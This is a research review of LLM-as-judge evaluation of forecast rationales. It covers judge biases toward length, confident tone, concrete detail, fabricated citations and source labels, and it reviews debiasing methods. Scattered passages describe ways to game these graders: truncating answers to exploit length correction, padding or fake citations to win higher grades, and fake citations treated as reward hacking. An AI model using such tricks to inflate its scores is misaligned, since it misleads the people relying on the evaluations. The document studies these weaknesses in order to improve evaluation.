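Every model in Prophet Arena receives the same news summaries and market prices and gives a probability for each possible outcome, normally with a three-sentence rationale. To study the reasoning more closely, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that drew out more explicit reasoning, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the output for a sample of 100 events. The judge's instructions included, as a benchmark, a human expert's evaluation of a forecast on an unrelated event. Claude gave scores from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

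| Dimension | What a 5 requires |
|---|---|
| Sources | A direct, authoritative source for every fact |
| Evidence | Every critical piece of evidence, ranked by importance, with insight into what drives the outcome |
| Combination and weighting | Explicit numerical weights, each with a justification |
| Uncertainties | Several specific uncertainties, with their effect on the probability |
| Mapping to probabilities | Probabilities that a reader can derive mathematically from the evidence and weights |

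Yang and colleagues didn't compare styles of reasoning, so the effect on reference-class arguments has to be inferred. A rationale about a North Korean missile launch could use a base rate or a narrative, and either could be short or long. The short base-rate version might read "This has happened in 2 of the last 40 quarters, so 5 percent", and the short narrative might read "Kim feels ignored and wants attention, so 30 percent". The long narrative might describe Kim's motives in detail, cite news reports and discuss what could change his mind.

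The long base-rate version cites the record its count comes from and adds a second reference class with a rate of 14 percent. It justifies weighting the first class at 70 percent and the second at 30 percent, and shows how other weights would change the forecast. The chosen weights give 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 14 = 7.7 percent. The scores below are guesses based on the rubric's wording, not scores from a judge.

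| Dimension | Short base rate | Short narrative | Long narrative | Long base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Combination and weighting | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Uncertainties | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mapping to probabilities | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The short base-rate argument loses marks because it includes no source, no account of what drives launches and no statement of uncertainty. It gets full marks only for mapping, since anyone can check that 2/40 is 5 percent. If these guesses are about right, a long narrative would score higher on the rubric than a one-line base rate, but at equal length the base rate would score higher. A narrative of any length has trouble with mapping because motives rarely lead to a particular number.

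The rubric could also be too generous to a bad base rate. o3's forecast for the egg recall should score well on mapping because its arithmetic is easy to follow. A strict judge would deduct marks under sources because the base rate has no source. But the more serious mistake was using a reference class that didn't fit the case, and no dimension covers that.

The rubric ranks market prices below primary data and reputable news, which probably gives them too little credit. Models that had only market data forecast almost as well on average as models that also had the news, and no model's Brier score beat the market's 0.187 by more than 0.003. A forecaster who adopted the market price would be hard to beat on accuracy but would get a poor grade, for much the same reason as a forecaster who gave a one-line base rate.

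### Grades and accuracy

In Prophet Arena, models with higher average grades also tend to forecast more accurately. The table gives each model's average grade on the 100 events and its Brier score on the full set of 1,367 events, about three-quarters of which are sports events. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Judge's average grade | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.88 | 0.184 |
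| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.73 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The rank correlation between good grades and good Brier scores is 0.89. Much of that comes from the last three models in the table, which don't reason before answering and did worst on both measures. Without them the correlation is about 0.7, based on only eight entries, three of which are the same model at different settings. Many of the Brier scores are also too close together to rank with confidence. Claude doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since it put its own forecasts eighth.

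Yang and colleagues attribute the better forecasts to better reasoning, because the models differed most on combining evidence and on mapping it to a probability. GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.95 points on combining evidence and by 0.30 on mapping it to a probability, and the two tied on evidence. The data could also be explained by more capable models both writing better and forecasting better. A comparison between models resembles the forecaster-level comparisons in ACE, where human ratings tracked accuracy much better than they did for single forecasts. Yang and colleagues don't appear to report how well their judge's grades track accuracy for single forecasts.

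*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting time series such as electricity demand and share prices, similarly found that models with higher grades from an LLM judge consistently had lower forecast errors. This too is a comparison between models. The paper also describes a "narrative bias", in which models write fluent but logically inconsistent reasoning that makes their forecasts worse in highly random fields such as finance.

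Their error measure divides a forecast's errors by the errors from repeating the value from one season earlier. That naive forecast resembles a crude outside view. A result above 1 means that the model's reasoned forecast was less accurate than the naive one. However, the benchmark's reference explanations are step-by-step narratives about trends and events, and the researchers kept revising them until the resulting forecasts beat the naive one. A judge that grades answers by their resemblance to these explanations would probably give little credit to a bare appeal to history.

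Better-looking reasoning didn't make the Prophet Arena models more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared each model's Brier score under a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning with its score under the ordinary prompt. The difference was positive for six of the twelve models and negative for the other six, averaging 0.0006. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompt mainly produces a structured summary of a forecast the model would have made anyway.

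The ACE forecasters who were promised credit for good form also wrote more without becoming much more accurate. The comparison doesn't test whether fuller write-ups get higher grades, but if they do, a model can raise its grade without changing its forecast.

### Grading against what happened later

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) is another forecasting benchmark, and it doesn't rely on a judge's opinion of the text. It tests LLM agents on 345 questions that had already resolved, giving them a simulated date for each question and hiding everything published after it. An agent submits an answer, a probability and its sources. In some conditions it also builds a graph of dated events, with links to show which caused which.

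The answer key is a second graph, which other LLM agents build from articles available up to the question's resolution. These agents estimate how strongly each event pushed towards or away from the outcome, and how confident they are in the estimate. The five events with the highest product of the two become the key events. The grades for reasoning and evidence are then

key-event recall = key events that appear in the agent's graph / 5

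source precision = cited sources that also appear in the answer key's evidence / all cited sources

An event counts as a match only if the descriptions are similar and the dates fall within seven days of each other.

A forecaster who relied on a reference class would do very badly here, though this is again an inference. Two launches from years ago are unlikely to be among the five events that led to this year's outcome, so a graph containing only those launches would probably score zero for recall. A database of past launches may not be among the key's sources either. Agents also submit a written rationale, but the formulas don't use it, so a sound base-rate argument there could help only by improving the forecast, which is graded separately. Key-event recall may be a useful test of causal understanding, but it can't serve as a general measure of how well someone has reasoned about a probability.

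A high grade isn't a strong sign of a correct answer. Chi and colleagues compared the grades of correct and incorrect forecasts using six models, and left out questions a model might have known about from training.

| Condition | Recall, correct | Recall, incorrect | Source precision, correct | Source precision, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, no search | 5.1% | 4.7% | n/a | n/a |
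| Search, no graph | n/a | n/a | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and causal graph | 10.8% | 8.0% | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 15.0% | 12.9% | 70.1% | 64.8% |

With search and a graph, correct forecasts recovered an average of 0.54 key events out of five, and incorrect ones recovered 0.40. The difference in relevant sources cited was larger but varied between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's incorrect forecasts sometimes cited more relevant sources than its correct ones.

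Building a causal graph also didn't help the agents find the right answer. Without search, 58.7 percent of answers were correct when the model answered directly and 56.6 percent when it built a graph first. With search, the figures were 68.8 and 64.4 percent. Chi and colleagues think the agents had trouble turning a set of causes into a probability. A base rate could have given them a starting probability, but none of the conditions told agents to use one, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped.

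The answer key also contains errors. Human annotators checked 492 of its events and accepted 68.3 percent. They rejected 23.0 percent as factually wrong, usually because the cited article didn't support the event, and left the rest unresolved. If key events are only as reliable as the others, three to four of the five would pass on average. The annotators also didn't check every causal link or impact estimate, and the impact estimates determine which events count as key.

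### Why agreement isn't enough

Yang and colleagues tested their judge by having people grade 170 of the forecasts with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models. The human and LLM scores differed by an average of 0.42 points on the five-point scale, and more than 94 percent of the pairs were within one point.

A judge that gave every forecast a 4 without reading it could match those figures. If people gave 30 percent of forecasts a 3, 60 percent a 4 and 10 percent a 5, that judge would be off by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one. Prophet Arena's judge clearly does better, since its average grades for different models vary by more than a point. But a correlation between the human and LLM scores would be more informative than the average gap, and Yang and colleagues don't give one.

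Another way to test whether a judge attends to the reasoning is to give it reasoning from a different case. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) does this with time-series forecasts. GPT-5.4 rated how well explanations supported the model's output, first with each explanation matched to its own output and then with it paired with the output for a different series. Matched explanations averaged 3.26 out of 5 and mismatched ones 2.53, so the judge was responding to the content, though it still gave mismatched explanations more than half marks on average.

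Even real agreement between graders may reflect only a shared habit. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule on freedom of expression complaints and explain its predictions. Three senior law students and three LLM judges, each from a different developer, rated how fully each step of the explanation covered the Court's reasoning.

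The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 among the LLM judges and only 0.09 among the students. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time, but nearly all of them were near the top of the scale, so they would often have been that close by chance. Prophet Arena's 94 percent could also partly reflect chance.

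Each judge's scores correlated with the students' average at between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own and can't replace human graders. That conclusion may slightly underrate the judges. If the alpha of 0.09 roughly equals the average correlation between two students, the average of three students has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. The best judge's 0.33 looks less poor against that ceiling, though the weakest judge's 0.16 is still well below it.

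Neither kind of agreement would have helped much in picking out correct predictions. Across 60 graded explanations, the students' scores correlated with correctness at 0.08. A prompt written with a legal expert led to the most complete legal reasoning, and its predictions were correct in 77 percent of cases. The Court found a violation in 77 percent of those cases, so always predicting a violation would have been just as accurate. The students deliberately graded legal reasoning rather than accuracy, and would rightly have given that strategy no marks.

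### The question put to the judge

Judges can also fail because they are instructed to do the wrong thing. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of why a rule system had denied a request. In one example, a family applied for public housing and an LLM correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. But the family also owned a suitable home, which was enough to disqualify it, so it would be turned down again even if it reduced its assets and reapplied.

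The rules are exact, so a program can check whether any change to the facts in an explanation would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V had three LLM judges rate 2,800 explanations that twenty models gave for denials, most of which had several independent reasons. The last two columns give the chance that a judge rated an explanation that passed this check above one that failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

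| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | Asked if the reasons are correct | Asked if acting on the explanation would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges' high marks for correctness barely helped identify which explanations would work. Two of the three judges could identify them when the prompt asked directly. Ratings of overall quality also identified them well, but partly because the prompt had just asked whether the advice would work. When GPT-6 Luna answered each question separately, the score for how well its quality ratings identified these explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

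For forecasts, the equivalent would be to ask a judge how accurate the forecast is likely to be instead of how good the reasoning is. The gain would surely be smaller, because GPT-6 Luna could work out from the housing rules whether the family would be turned down again, but careful reading can't determine whether North Korea will launch a missile. Still, a judge that treats base rates as a sign of accuracy might give them more credit when asked to rate accuracy.

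### An experiment to settle it

No published study appears to have given LLM judges the same forecast in base-rate and narrative form, or to have correlated an LLM judge's overall grade with accuracy across individual forecasts. The composite from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues comes closest, but they fitted its weights by regression on outcomes, so it doesn't show what a judge would reward without those weights.

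A suitable experiment could start with 500 unresolved questions, so that no judge knows the answers. Each question needs a real reference class and an honest narrative that support about the same probability. The researchers would write four rationales per question: a sound base-rate argument, a sound narrative, and a flawed version of each. The flawed base-rate argument might use a class that doesn't fit the case, and the flawed narrative might rest on something that is always true, such as Kim's liking for attention.

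All four would have the same probability, length, number of sources, number of figures and amount of stated doubt, because LLM judges favour longer answers and can be swayed by fake references and rich formatting, according to research summarised in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). An LLM could do the rewriting, using the double rewriting from *RATE* to cancel out unintended improvements. People would have to check that the counts and reported events are real.

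Several judges from different developers would then grade every text three times, using a different prompt in a separate request each time. They would rate only overall quality with the first prompt, apply Prophet Arena's rubric with the second, and estimate with the third how many Brier points better or worse than the crowd the forecast is likely to do. The third prompt is the most useful because it measures a judge's preference for base rates in the same units as the effect of base rates on accuracy.

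Measuring that effect requires a second set of forecasts. A model would answer each question twice, once from a reference class and once from the particulars of the case, with the same word limit and no fixed probability. If the reference-class forecasts scored 0.015 Brier points better on average, but the judges had predicted an advantage of only 0.005 for the base-rate texts in the matched set, the judges would be crediting base rates with about a third of their actual benefit.

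The number of questions needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences / size of the difference)²

Detecting an average gap of 0.1 points in grades takes about 500 questions if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Detecting a gain of 0.015 in Brier score takes about the same number if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. Both standard deviations are assumed, and a small pilot study could replace them with measured ones.

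The matched texts would cover only questions where the two methods roughly agree. Base rates are probably most valuable when a vivid story would lead a forecaster to a very different number, and only the second set of forecasts would include those cases.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues estimate that scoring a rationale on all sixty of their patterns with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost just under two cents. At that price, five judges could grade all 2,000 texts under all three prompts for about $540. Most of the money would go to paying people to check 500 base rates against the historical record.

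## Length, confidence and detail as biases in LLM judges

Besides reasoning differently, a base-rate argument tends to be shorter than a narrative, often includes a doubt about whether the past is a good guide, and uses counts as its details instead of names and news. Researchers have tested how LLM judges respond to length, doubt and detail, but on general questions rather than forecasts.

### Length

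AlpacaEval is a benchmark that scores a language model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a baseline model. The 2024 version had 805 instructions and used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change the score. By definition, the baseline model scores 50 percent against itself. Its score rose to 64.3 percent when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they told it to be concise.

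Their correction starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term measures how much better the model is than the baseline overall, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

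where φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous answer gets little more credit than a long one. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate, which estimates what would have happened if both answers had been equally long.

Suppose φ is 0.8 and a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds of a win are 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the model wins 65 percent of the time. With the length term set to zero, it wins 50 percent of the time.

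On the real data, the correction narrowed the gap between the scores for the concise and detailed prompts, from 22.9 and 64.3 percent to 41.9 and 51.6 percent. It also brought the model rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement just missed statistical significance (p = .07).

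A developer could exploit length correction by truncating a model's answers to instructions it handles badly, so that the correction attributes the resulting losses to length. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute such losses to the model first.

The length bias measured in newer judges depends on the test. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding any facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used 2,391 pairs of real answers from the MT-Bench benchmark and correlated each judge's choices with the difference in length. The two studies have five judges in common.

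| Judge | Bias score, padded answers | Correlation with length, real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that the bias is now small. But real answers that differ in length usually differ in quality too, which gives a judge better reasons to choose between them. A padded answer differs from its original in almost nothing but length, so a weak preference for length is more likely to decide the outcome. Forecast rationales may be more like the padded pairs, because a judge can't look up which forecast will turn out right.

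The negative scores are only weak evidence that some judges prefer short answers. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which may well be chance. Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40 percent of their length, and all five judges chose the full version at least 88 percent of the time. So GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 do favor longer answers when the extra length adds something.

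### Confidence

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for testing how judges treat expressions of doubt. It uses 2,000 answers to factual questions, which people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added a phrase such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to each answer without changing its content, and human annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural. The judges saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the answer matched it. The table shows how often the judges accepted correct answers written by GPT-4.

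| Judge | No added phrase | Phrase of certainty | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Expressions of doubt lowered the scores GPT-4o gave as a judge by 19 points, even though it had been given the correct answer. One of the added phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could take as declining to answer. Human graders didn't take it that way, and their accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3 percent with no added phrase and 87.0 percent with a phrase expressing doubt.

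Expressions of doubt affected GPT-4o less when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer than in the first test. It picked the correct one 93.3 percent of the time when neither contained an added phrase, and 88.3 percent when only the correct one expressed doubt. But three of the other four judges were affected more than in the first test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, fell from 77.3 to 58.0 percent. Expressing certainty didn't help an answer either. When the correct answer expressed doubt and the incorrect one expressed certainty, GPT-4o was right 90.3 percent of the time, slightly above the 88.3 percent when the incorrect one was a plain statement. The judges mostly favoured plain statements, so a forecaster gains nothing from writing "undoubtedly" and may lose marks for writing "I'm not sure".

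Newer judges seem much less sensitive to uncertain wording. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They had an LLM rewrite the wrong answers in assertive language and the right answers in uncertain language. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent, and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. However, these questions have known answers, and tone could still matter more for forecasts, where the judge can't know the outcome.

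Reward models can also respond to numerical confidence scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by adding a prompt that explained the confidence scale and a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer. The paper compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, whether or not the answer was good.

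A forecaster who gives an event a 5 percent chance is almost certain that it won't happen. But a reward model that has learned to prefer high numbers at the end of an answer might mark the forecast down as if it expressed low confidence, which would hurt base-rate arguments about rare events. Neither EMBER nor Leng and colleagues tested probabilities of this kind.

### Detail

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) define "concreteness bias" as giving more credibility to answers with specific details, such as citations of authorities, numerical values and complex terminology. They looked for it in cases where judges had chosen the wrong answer, then built test pairs in which the wrong answer had more of these details. They kept the longer answer in each pair less than twice the length of the shorter one so that length wouldn't explain the result.

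GPT-4o chose the right answer in 92.9 percent of the concreteness tests, GPT-3.5 in 60.7 percent and Llama 3 8B in 53.6 percent. The tests used only 14 pairs, each shown in both orders, so GPT-4o's score means two mistakes in 28. The tests also exaggerate the bias of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, because the researchers found the biases by studying mistakes that these and other models had made.

Made-up citations still mislead LLM judges from 2026. In another test by Yin and colleagues, the wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions cited invented research, such as a 2025 study by a "Dr. Smith at MIT", while the right answers had no citations. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8 percent of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2 percent, and Gemma 4 only 51.0 percent, which is about chance.

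Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered pairs, so some of those errors could come from a lack of knowledge. That can't be the main explanation for Gemma 4, which scored 92.8 percent on the confidence test built from the same set of questions. Length may also have contributed, because adding a citation and scholarly jargon makes an answer longer.

Labels that give an answer's supposed source or date can also bias a judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. Judges also favoured answers labelled as recent. Their written explanations rarely mentioned either kind of label, so a developer who relies on those explanations could miss these biases.

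The evidence that automated graders prefer specific answers is mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers vaguer by replacing a few precise claims with many broad ones. For example, an explanation of how exercise reduces visceral fat became a list of general benefits for weight, health and well-being. Human raters and reward models disagreed about more than half of these pairs, and the models favoured the vague versions much more often. LLM judges also differed most from human preferences on vagueness and length.

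These results are compatible if judges reward both authoritative-looking detail and the number of points covered. The vague rewrites covered more topics than the originals. A reference-class argument has precise figures but often makes only one point, while a narrative can list half a dozen factors with no indication of how much each matters. If so, judges would score a reference-class argument higher for its figures and lower for covering so little.

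### Expected effects on reference-class arguments

The table applies these findings to a typical reference-class argument. All the effects in the last column are predictions.

| Feature of the argument | Evidence from general answers | Expected effect on its grade |
|---|---|---|
| It is short | Some judges favour padding and others don't | Lower with some judges |
| It expresses doubt about the past as a guide | Large effect on GPT-4o, small on judges from 2026 | Lower, but less so with newer judges |
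| It gives counts and percentages | A few hand-made tests from 2024 | Higher, whether or not the figures are true |
| It names no actors or experts | Invented citations and "expert" labels sway judges | Lower |
| It contains no fresh news | Judges favour answers labelled as recent | Lower |
| It makes a single point | Judges favour broad coverage | Lower |

These effects can favor different rationales in the same pair. Suppose two invented answers to the question about North Korea give the same forecast. The base-rate version reads: "Launches of this kind came in 2 of the last 40 quarters, or 5 percent. I'm not sure the past is a reliable guide here, but I say 5 percent."

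The narrative version is nearly three times as long: "Kim Jong Un has more to gain from waiting. Talks with Washington resumed last week, and he will not give the Americans an excuse to walk out while sanctions relief is still on the table. Beijing has also told him privately that a launch now would cost him fuel shipments, according to a former diplomat quoted on Tuesday. His generals want a test, but none of them will challenge him over it. He will hold his fire until the talks end. I say 5 percent."

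The next table shows how often two imaginary judges would choose the narrative if the texts differed in only one respect. The length figures correspond to Soumik's scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with ties split evenly. The other figures are invented. To combine the figures, we convert each percentage to log-odds, as in the AlpacaEval regression, and add the results.

| Difference between the texts | Judge that favours length | Judge that doesn't |
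|---|---|---|
| The narrative is longer | 70% | 44% |
| The base-rate version expresses doubt | 60% | 50% |
| The base-rate version has a count and a rate | 35% | 35% |
| The narrative has a source and fresh news | 60% | 60% |
| All of these together | 74% | 39% |

One judge seems to prefer narratives and the other base rates, although both give the same credit for a count, a source and news. If the forecaster removed the expressions of doubt and the two texts were equally long, the judge that favours longer texts would choose the narrative only 45 percent of the time, so its apparent preference for narratives came from the length and the doubt.

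The calculation assumes that the effects are additive, which nobody has checked for rationales. The prediction that LLM judges grade base-rate arguments lower overall is therefore plausible but unconfirmed for short, hesitant rationales. The biases could well favour a longer base-rate rationale that states its source and gives several figures.

### Debiasing methods and their costs

Developers can correct the grades afterwards, change the judge's instructions or train the judge differently. The table lists five methods, each with a measured benefit and a drawback.

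| Method | Benefit | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length control by regression | Range of win rates narrows from 41 points to 10 | Can remove credit for useful content |
| Warning the judge about citations | Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rises from 78.8% to 90.6% | May penalise real citations |
| Having the judge review its decision | Gemma 4's accuracy with misleading length rises from 76.4% to 91.6% | Extra model calls |
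| Training a reward model on OffsetBias | Accuracy on length tests rises from 41.2% to 82.4% | Accuracy on "familiar knowledge" tests falls from 91.7% to 58.3% |
| Training reward models on biased rewrites | Disagreement with people falls from 39.4% to 32.5% | Disagreement about list formatting rises from 12.6% to 17.3% |

Length control would help a one-line base rate compete with a long narrative. But it treats the words a good reference-class argument needs, such as those that name a source or compare a second reference class, the same as padding. Setting the same word limit for every rationale avoids part of that problem, because forecasters then have to decide what is worth including.

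Warnings add only a few words to the prompt. The warning about citations helped all three judges that Yin and colleagues tested, and it helped more than asking them to review their decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of the 500 citation pairs wrong. With the warning, it corrected 62 of these but got three others wrong that it had previously got right. The review corrected only 28. During the review, the model often identified a citation as fake but still called its decision unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

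However, only the wrong answers in this test had citations, so a judge that always rejected the answer with a citation would have got a perfect score. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a warned judge can tell real authority from fake. The same warning could lead a judge to give a lower grade to a forecast that cites a base rate from a real database. A better test would also include pairs in which the right answer cites a genuine source.

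Prompting was less effective at reducing length bias. Soumik compared nine strategies, including scoring by a rubric, reasoning step by step and showing the answers in both orders. Combining those three raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0 to 69.5 percent but required twice as many model calls. No strategy consistently reduced the preference for longer answers across the judges.

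Training can change a judge's preferences more directly. For the *OffsetBias* data, Park and colleagues collected 8,504 pairs of answers in which the worse answer looked better. In some pairs, a strong model answered a slightly different question, while a weaker model answered the right one. In others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a polished answer with a deliberate mistake. Adding these pairs to the ordinary training data of a judge based on Llama 3 8B raised its score on the full set of bias tests from 66.3 to 85.0 percent. The researchers warn that training on counterexamples can create the opposite bias, and recommend using the pairs only alongside other data.

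Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewrites for training as well as for testing. They took existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers where neither answer had a given bias, had GPT-4o add the bias to the rejected one, and trained the reward models to prefer the unchanged answer. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose for list formatting and flattery, which the researchers attributed to overcorrection, since before this training the models hadn't favoured the biased version more than people did. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

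To correct for stated confidence, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model on answers with random confidence scores, so that it learned to prefer high scores on answers people had preferred and low scores on answers they had rejected. They then used it to train a version of Llama 3 8B. On school maths problems, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller than with an uncorrected reward model, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Its scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same.

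Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1.0. An answer with a reward of 1.5 gets 1.9 if the model states 90 percent confidence, but 1.2 if it states 20 percent. An answer with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90 percent confidence and 0.8 at 20 percent, so the model does better by stating low confidence.

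This adjustment works only if the reward model already scores quality well. If it gives sound base-rate arguments below-average rewards, the adjustment will teach the model being trained to express doubt about them. Other judges may then score those arguments lower because of the doubt.

Training a judge to grade forecasts poses a similar difficulty, because the judge must reward true counts of past cases and penalize invented ones. If every count in the training data were invented and appeared in the worse rationale, the judge could learn to distrust all base rates. The data would also need pairs in which the better rationale has a true count and the worse one has a false count or none. Other pairs, labelled as ties, could contain the same base-rate argument with and without padding.

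A person or program has to establish which counts are true. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports partial success at checking whether cited sources exist. An LLM judge that received evidence from an automated citation checker caught 78 percent of fabricated citations, and 78 percent of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Checking a base rate takes more work, because the cited database can exist and still contain 9 launches where the forecaster reported 2.

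## Agreement with the conclusion and knowledge of the outcome

An LLM judge may have its own estimate of whether North Korea will launch a missile, and if the question has already resolved, it may have information about the outcome. Either can lead it to grade the forecast instead of the reasoning. This particularly affects base-rate arguments because, on many questions, they all lead to low forecasts.

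### Judges with opinions

Language models usually favor one side of a question. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two opposed positions, and their choices split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 model-question pairs. However, an uneven split may reflect only a slight preference.

No published experiment appears to have varied only whether an argument's conclusion matched an LLM judge's opinion and then compared the grades. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Judging Against the Reference*, using short factual answers. They asked thirteen judges whether an answer matched a reference answer, then replaced the true reference with a false one, such as the wrong goalkeeper. The judges still only had to compare two texts, but the reference now contradicted what they had learned in training. The table shows their accuracy on science questions when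 the false reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50 percent. Judges lost the most points by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. In another test, when the researchers replaced the reference with an answer the judge believed, the loss almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the procedure, but they did so less reliably when the reference contradicted their beliefs. More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem, though GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

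GPT-5's result is only partly reassuring for forecasts. It shows that a judge can disregard a belief when given an exact standard, but an instruction to grade a forecast's reasoning doesn't provide one.

Judging syllogisms is closer to grading an argument, because the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows, whether or not it is believable. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. In one valid example, the premises were that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals, and the conclusion was that whales walk. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when a syllogism's validity matched the believability of its conclusion than when the two conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for a weak one.

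Those gaps may have little to do with belief. Half the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 items in the "agreed" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflicted" group. A model that called every syllogism invalid would therefore show a gap of 52 points, even if believability had no effect on its answers.

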